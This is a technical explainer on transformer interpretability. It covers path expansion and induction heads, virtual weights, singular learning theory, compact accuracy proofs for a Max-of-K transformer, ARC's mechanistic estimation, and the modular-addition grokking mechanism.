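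A typical head in Elhage's models has 64 dimensions and reads a 768-dimensional residual stream, which gives it 196,608 weights. $R$ and $S$ have 4,096 entries each, so the weights can move in 8,192 independent directions without changing any output. Many newer models have less freedom in $R$ because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Only an $R$ that commutes with those rotations preserves the scores.

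### Two layers and induction heads

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first layer. Multiplying out again gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E t_j + \sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_j \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E t_j$$

where $h$ runs over all heads, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second. The terms in the last sum are new. Each describes a "virtual attention head", a pair of heads that moves information in two hops. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information two positions forward.

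The second layer's attention scores expand too. Queries and keys each contain the token's embedding plus the output of every first-layer head, so with 12 heads per layer a score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Altogether, a later head can use the output of an earlier one in three ways:

| Type | What the earlier head changes | Measured by the size of |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | what the later head looks for | $W_{QK}^{h_2\top} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
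| Key composition | what it finds at each position | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| Value composition | what it moves | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |

The "size" of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of its two factors, then subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

In the two-layer model studied in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the important kind of composition was key composition between a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token and several second-layer heads, which the paper named induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed that copy.

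Take the sequence "red fox saw red". In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position copies information about the preceding token into the residual stream. The vector at "fox" now also records that "red" came before. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "red" forms a query from "red" and compares it with keys that it builds from this added information. If we suppose that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives these weights:

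| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | fox | red | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | saw | fox | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | red | saw | 0 | 0.007 |

The head attends to "fox", and its OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit for "fox". A one-layer model cannot do this because its key for "fox" contains nothing about the word before it.

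In the algebra, the match comes from a single one of the 169 terms:

$$t_i^\top\, W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\; t_{j-1}$$

This term is large when the current token equals the token before position $j$, provided that the matrix in the middle mostly matches tokens with themselves. The theory therefore predicts positive eigenvalues for this matrix and for the OV circuit, and the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both. This is reasonable evidence for the theory, because Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by the size of the matrix, and a large matrix could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of completely random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

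One figure in the paper was wrong because a bug in the code for measuring composition hid some of the composition. The corrected figure shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The role of the previous-token head did not change.

Virtual attention heads mattered little in this model. Elhage and colleagues recorded all attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and only the two-hop terms removed. Removing these terms barely affected the loss.

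### Where the expansion stops

MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and path expansion does not work across them because each neuron's activation function is nonlinear. We can still multiply out the weights leading up to a neuron's input, and separately those from its output onwards.

Layer normalisation causes a smaller problem. Its scale differs between layers and between inputs, so it is hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

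The number of terms also grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, the logits of a two-layer attention-only model have 169 terms, even with the attention patterns held fixed. Twelve layers would give $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. The expansion is most useful for very small models. Researchers have since used it to prove a bound on the accuracy of a tiny transformer that finds the largest number in a list.

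### Virtual weights that do harm

Even a small model with few paths is harder to interpret than the algebra suggests. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer model with four heads, an MLP and no layer normalisation. To expand the paths through the MLP, they replaced it with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate it. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

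These weights cannot all be right, because they can't be set independently. The direct path, for instance, has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million, but they all come from two matrices with about a million entries each. Some entries are therefore side effects of others, which means that superposition also occurs in the weights, not just in the activations.

Turner and colleagues found a clear case in the word ACETYLCHOLINE where reading any single path would be misleading. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct-path weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The direct path raises "Mrs" the most, the attention path raises "ely" and the MLP path raises "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it scores fairly well on all three paths.

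They scored each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance weights each token by its output probability $p$. If a weight affects only one logit, the variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. A weight that adds 2 to a token with a probability of 0.01% therefore scores about 0.0002, while one that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 30% scores about 0.1. The first weight is twice as large but about 500 times less effective. For the same reason, the weight for "utions" is around a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

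The most effective weights in a random sample were all helpful. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together, so filtering weights by effectiveness alone cannot remove all the interference. Deleting the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The final training loss was 3.33.

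Even after this pruning, 15% of the 331 million weights remain. That is about 50 million, far more than the original model has. Roughly half of all sampled weights were helpful on average, so a better score would probably not shrink the model much further. Turner and colleagues attribute the lack of sparsity to the choice of units. They suspect, though nobody has yet shown, that the same model could look sparse if it were described in terms of languages or parts of speech, for example, instead of individual tokens.

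### The same head on broad data

In larger models, researchers often infer a head's role from its behaviour on one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking such roles against a broad sample of text and applies it to heads from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Earlier work found an attention head that helps measure the width of a line of text. On broad data, the same head also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attention between the two year tokens is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit found only by testing one year after another. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and it seems to copy, more generally, whatever the model has marked as relevant.

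A third head was harder to interpret. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This explains only part of what the head does in real text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", for a reason that the tokens alone don't reveal. The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is an example of key composition, the mechanism behind induction heads, in a commercial model.

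Induction heads become more abstract in larger models. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches sounds, so at "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the probability of another line break. Its matching differs from that in the two-layer model, but its OV circuit copies in the same way.

### Singular learning theory

The 8,192 free directions in a head make its weights harder to interpret. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, treats such directions as information and measures how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises.

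Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. If a model has two weights and a loss of $u^2 + v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The smallest possible OV circuit has one output weight $u$ and one value weight $v$. If its loss is $(uv-1)^2$, every point on the curve $uv = 1$ has zero loss. The low-loss region is a strip along this curve with width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The data determine only the product of the two weights. A lower LLC therefore means a simpler solution,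 in the sense that the data constrain fewer directions in weight space.

Nobody can compute this volume for a real network. The usual estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average runs over weights that a sampler finds by taking small, noisy training steps while a penalty pulls it back towards $w^*$.

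Induction heads form abruptly, which makes their formation a natural test for this theory. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as its induction heads formed.

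Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) while training a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve went flat, then checked what the model had learned in each stage. The model learned which tokens follow which in the first 900 steps and common short phrases by step 6,500. Previous-token heads began to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Path expansion would lead us to expect this order, since an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head.

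The LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, as if the model were becoming simpler, and the theory does not yet explain why. The LLC curve also doesn't measure induction specifically, so Hoogland and colleagues identified the heads with separate measurements of attention and composition. The paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports, because changes that happen together need not cause each other.

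*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to parts of a model, estimating an LLC for each head while holding all other weights fixed. Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training. Heads that follow a simple rule, like induction heads, ended up with lower LLCs than heads that memorise phrases. The two induction heads finished with almost equal LLCs, but one had a much higher LLC when measured using the loss on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head deals more with punctuation and special characters.

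Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went on to measure how each head responds to a change in the data. Let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only one head's weights move, and let $h$ be the share of some new kind of text in the data. The head's susceptibility is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle\phi\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

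where the angle brackets are an average over sampled weights and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The second form is convenient because it needs no retraining. The team computed susceptibilities for each head on many individual tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second-strongest pattern separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from all the others, and it did so in all four training runs. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, however. Without a known circuit to compare it with, it would have been easy to overlook.

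In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a small language model with MLPs. They sorted tokens into 510 interpretable groups, such as grammatical patterns and mathematical notation. Half of these groups matched features from sparse autoencoders, which is encouraging because the two methods are so different.

The results at a larger scale are weaker. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used interventions to find a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, then examined the loss around its weights. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its normal size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the resulting estimates no longer described the trained model. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions,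 ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory, accounted for almost all of the estimate.

They also compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in the effect of ablating it, over 154 snapshots of training. The typical correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across the model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all components share. At the end of training, the rankings of components by LLC and by ablation effect agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but this correlation dropped to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

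## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest number

Path expansion reduces a one-layer attention-only transformer to a few tables, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of one such model into a proof that its accuracy is at least a certain value. They expected a better explanation to allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

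### The task and the mechanism

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and each whole number from 0 to 63 is a token. The model has one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no layer normalisation. Its answer is the number with the highest logit at the last position. The team trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and on average these answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

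The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number, and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The score rises by about 1.236 each time the attended number rises by 1, which multiplies the attention weight by $e^{1.236}$, or about 3.44. The output-value circuit raises the attended number's own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other logit.

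Using these averages, we can work through the sequence 10, 49, 50, 20. The head gives 50 a weight of 0.77, 49 a weight of 0.23, and 10 and 20 almost none. This puts the logit for 50 about 12 above that for 49. The direct path from the last number changes each logit by only about 2.5, so 50 stays ahead. On the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the lead shrinks to about 1.5, and the direct path could put 49 ahead.

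Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a lower bound $V(\theta, E)$ on the network's accuracy. For Max-of-4, it has to satisfy

$$V(\theta, E) \;\le\; \frac{1}{64^4}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[M_\theta(t) = \max(t)\big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } E$$

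The right-hand side is the share of the $64^4$ possible sequences $t$ that the model $M_\theta$ answers correctly. Because the inequality holds for every explanation, a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but never make it false. If someone claimed that the head prefers small numbers, the weights would not support the claim, and a valid verifier would probably return a bound close to zero.

Gross and colleagues build their explanation of the model into a program that estimates the model's accuracy. Each proof consists of a theorem that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and a record of the program's run on one set of weights. The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

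Two verifiers can bound the model's accuracy without any explanation of how the model works. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound for every model and takes no computation, but is useless. The other runs the model on every sequence and returns the exact accuracy. A vocabulary of $v$ numbers gives $v^K$ sequences of length $K$, or 16,777,216 for $v = 64$ and $K = 4$. The team estimates that this brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion, operations. For $K = 20$, it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

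A compact proof lies between these extremes. The verifier replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

### Removing cases

The first saving comes from the way attention combines the paths. Fix the largest number $m$ and the last number, and pick a wrong answer $y$. Let $s_j$ be the attention score at position $j$, let $g_j$ be the amount by which attending to that position favours $y$ over $m$, and let $d$ be the amount by which the direct path does. Then

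$$\text{logit}_y - \text{logit}_m = d + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} g_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(g_j + d)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model scores $m$ higher than $y$ if this fraction is negative. The denominator is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. The numerator is a sum with one term per position. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the numerator for 3, 7, 50, 20 is exactly halfway between those for 3, 3, 50, 20 and 7, 7, 50, 20, so it is negative if both of those are.

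The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. There are 87,360 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of the third number. According to the explanation, order hardly matters, so the verifier checks only the worst order. The proof is called "cubic" because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Most of the shortfall from 99.92% arises because the verifier counts a sequence as correct only if the model passes every check that the sequence depends on, so one failed check can disqualify many sequences that the model gets right.

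To run in less than cubic time, the verifier can't check every combination of three numbers. Suppose that the largest number is 50 and the last number is at most 45. According to the explanation, any number up to 45 gets at most about 0.2% of the attention that 50 gets. The verifier can therefore fairly safely ignore which small number is present and use the most harmful output that any of them could have. Similarly, it can replace the direct path from the actual last number with the most harmful direct path from any number.

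Minimising each part separately loosens the bound because the worst cases for different parts may never occur together. Gross and colleagues tighten it with the mean+diff trick. Suppose that $f$ is 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$, while $g$ lies between 9 and 11 when $y = 1$ and between −1 and 1 when $y = 2$. The sum $f + g$ is never below 9, but minimising the two separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because the minima occur at different values of $y$. If we first move the average of $g$ for each $y$ into $f$, the new $f$ is 10 in both cases, the remainder of $g$ is at least −1, and the bound becomes 10 − 1 = 9. On the trained models, the trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

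The last reduction in computation comes from approximating the score table, which has 64 × 64 entries. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest, so the table is very nearly the product of one column and one row, which together contain 128 numbers. The verifier uses this rank-one approximation and bounds the error separately. It can treat the direct path in a similar way.

| Verifier | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
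|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, approximate scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, approximate scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |
| Always returns 0 | none | 0% | not applicable |

The approximations don't reduce computation at this size, and would do so only with a larger vocabulary. None of the strategies avoids multiplying out the output-value circuit. The team could see that this circuit copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, but not how, and without that knowledge they found no way to bound it with less computation.

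The cubic proof also works on longer sequences. In under two minutes, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20.

### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues combined variants of these steps into 100 sub-cubic proof strategies. They ran these and the brute-force and cubic proofs, 102 in total, on all 151 models. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

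A proof's unexplained dimensions measure how much understanding it uses. They are the numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were true. Brute force assumes nothing, so it needs 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. Longer proofs tend to leave more dimensions unexplained. The count separates brute force from the cubic proof, and the cubic proof from the sub-cubic ones, but the sub-cubic counts in the table differ by a factor of two at most and do not follow the order of the bounds.

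The test of faithfulness is more direct. The same explanation fits some models better than others because their score tables are closer to rank one. For the strategies with the clearest trend, the guaranteed share of the true accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points when the ratio between the score table's first two singular values rose by 200. That ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between bounds. This supports the claim that better explanations give tighter bounds, though all the models share one task and one mechanism.

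Proof length also gives a concrete meaning to an explanation's complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula left undefined. However, proof length measures the work left for a computer, and a person might find a longer proof easier to follow.

The compact proofs are a poor way to measure accuracy. Running the model on ten thousand random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points. The proofs are more useful for testing an explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out makes the proven bound weaker or the proof longer. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into the model.

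### Small errors in the worst case

The score table is a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. A verifier could save work by approximating each matrix with a rank-one matrix and bounding the four leftovers. Each leftover is small and looks like noise. But Gross and colleagues found that assuming the leftovers combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee on accuracy trivial. They call this the problem of structureless errors.

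Multiplying four matrices involves three sums over 32 dimensions, so the leftovers contribute $32^3$ = 32,768 products to each score. Suppose, for illustration, that each product has size 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, the products mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $0.001 \times \sqrt{32{,}768}$, or 0.18. If all the signs agree, the total is about 33.

Neighbouring numbers differ in score by 1.236, so an error of 0.18 hardly matters. But if each score can be wrong by 33 in either direction, the errors could reverse the order of the scores for two numbers as much as 53 apart, and the verifier can't guarantee that the head attends more to 50 than to 10.

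In this model, multiplying out the matrices removes the problem with a modest amount of extra computation. In a deep network, errors also pass through many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when these errors don't build up in practice, there is often no short proof that they won't. A weak bound could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but the noise has no structure that a proof could use.

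### Estimates in place of guarantees

One response is to estimate the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. A heuristic estimate treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are related. In the example above, the estimated error would be about 0.18. This estimate is not a proof, because the signs could still all agree.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-K project, has made such estimates its main research focus. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from a network's structure without ever assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The center has no formal definition of the term, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

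Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits, and a simple argument from its weights gives an estimated average output of 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only the 100 inputs we checked, giving $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, until someone found a structural reason for the pattern.

This makes sense if the aim is to estimate the chance of something that samples never contain, though it seems perverse for ordinary inputs. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, November 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it would take about $10^{18}$ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply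 the results.

The same post states a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let $M(c, x)$ be a network's output on input $x$ for a question $c$. The conjecture is that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than the weights up to a constant factor, from which a mechanistic estimator $G$ can achieve

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x M(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M(c,x)\big]$$

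in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would make with that many runs. The average over random questions is there to prevent cheating, since with only one question the "explanation" could simply state the answer.

### What the estimates have achieved

The clearest success so far concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output over random Gaussian inputs without running the network. They start with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. For example, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of its ReLU is 0.40. The values in later layers are not exactly Gaussian, so the method also tracks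 higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure the deviation.

For networks of fixed depth and width $n$ with polynomial activation functions, the method provably can reach a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling.

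The method does best on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also reports estimates that are competitive with sampling on other random problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula.

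Methods that avoid sampling remain weak on deep networks. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to estimate the outputs of random MLPs, and in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* it said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main phase used 32-layer networks, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to wider, 16-layer networks to make methods that don't sample more competitive.

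Training is a bigger obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and each training step to the inductive step. Training can make specific high-order deviations important, and the current method would miss them. The center hopes to record these deviations as training creates them, but it has not yet solved a non-trivial case.

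The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, shows that this work is still at an early stage. It describes tiny recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest number. For a network with 10 parameters, the team used the weights to calculate an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, they identified several neurons that track running maxima, and they used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. However, they could not estimate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as sampling can, partly because they had no way to handle the errors in their approximations.

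A compact proof succeeds if it beats brute force, while the center requires an estimate to match sampling. This difference explains why 432 parameters are too many for the center, even though the Max-of-4 transformer has about 8,300.

### Beyond toy models

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to small networks trained on permutations. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for large models, and argue that the main difficulty is finding faithful explanations of them. Because of structureless errors, even a faithful explanation may not be enough for a tight worst-case bound.

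Heuristic estimates might avoid that problem, but they would rely on explanations that only an algorithm has to read. The Alignment Research Center expects these explanations to be as large as the networks themselves and possibly just as incomprehensible to people.

Both approaches also need a precise statement of what to prove or estimate. Max-of-K has a known set of inputs and one correct answer for each. For a chatbot, developers have only examples of the inputs, and nobody has formally defined a good answer.

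## Modular addition by rotation

The Max-of-K transformer has no neurons, which are the hardest part of a transformer to describe with matrix algebra, but the most closely studied small transformer does. Its task is to add two whole numbers modulo $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Under addition modulo $p$, the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ form a cyclic group, which means adding 1 repeatedly reaches every number and then returns to the start.

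Rotations around a circle can do this addition. The numbers are spaced evenly around the circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Turning by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ leads to the position of $a+b$ modulo $p$, because full turns don't change the position. This also works if every angle is multiplied by a whole number $k$, called the frequency, which puts $a$ at $2\pi ka/p$. If $p$ is prime, every frequency from 1 to $p-1$ gives each number its own place, but the order depends on the frequency. With $p=113$ and $k=14$, for example, 8 is 112/113 of the way around the circle, right next to 0.

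### The mechanism for p = 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model has four attention heads, 512 neurons and no layer normalisation. Its input is "$a$ $b$ =", and it gives its answer $c$ at the equals sign. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

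The embedding stores each number $a$ as points on circles, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $k$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The later layers rely mainly on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The next step is to add the angles, which requires multiplication. If we write $u$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $v$ for the angle $w_k b$, then

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$
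$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v$$

An attention head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times a value, and both depend on the input. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so if the weight on $a$ is $A$, the weight on $b$ is about $1-A$. In the trained model, $A$ is close to $\frac12 + \alpha(\cos u - \cos v)$, plus a similar sine term that we can leave out here. If the values are sines, the head's output is

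$$A\sin u + (1-A)\sin v = \tfrac12(\sin u + \sin v) + \alpha(\cos u - \cos v)(\sin u - \sin v)$$

Multiplying out the last product gives $-\alpha\sin(u+v)$, which is what the model needs, and some terms that involve only $a$ or only $b$.

Only two of the four heads do this, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have attention weights that add up to about 1 and nearly identical output-value circuits, so together they just pass on the sum of the two embeddings. The MLP must therefore form the products for the other three frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by showing that a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. They did not explain how ReLU neurons come to compute such formulas.

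The last step compares the sum with every possible answer. The output weights multiply the two results by $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ and add them, which gives

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest logit, but the margin is small. With $k=1$, the closest wrong answers are the two neighbouring numbers, and their logits are lower by $1-\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015. Every other frequency has the same smallest margin, but the closest wrong answers are different. For $k=14$, they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer.

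Several frequencies together do much better because they have different close rivals. This table shows the five cosines, with equal weights, for answers that are wrong by 1, 8 and 16:

| Error in $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum | Gap to right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 | 6.97 |
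| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

With five frequencies, the smallest gap is 2.41, at an error of 16 in either direction, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as its closest rival, the model needs a gap of 6.9. It would have to multiply a single cosine by about 4,500, but the sum of five by only 2.9. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so using five frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty.

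### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the model's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. Under this explanation, only ten directions matter at the MLP, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

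These are strong results, but the explanation does not match the network perfectly. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits. The explanation outperforms the network because it leaves out the remaining 5%, which is mostly harmful noise. The original loss was only about 0.00000024, so even a 70% change makes no practical difference to the answers.

Four other training runs produced the same mechanism with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

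### Grokking

The model memorised its training pairs early, but it got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the other pairs then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to study the long plateau. They measured the loss with only the five final frequencies kept (restricted loss) and the training loss with those five removed (excluded loss). Until pass 1,400, removing the frequencies made no difference, so the model was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The rotation mechanism was growing alongside the memorised answers. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised part disappeared. The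 mechanism therefore developed gradually, even though the test loss makes the change look sudden. These measures cannot forecast grokking, because they depend on knowing the final frequencies.

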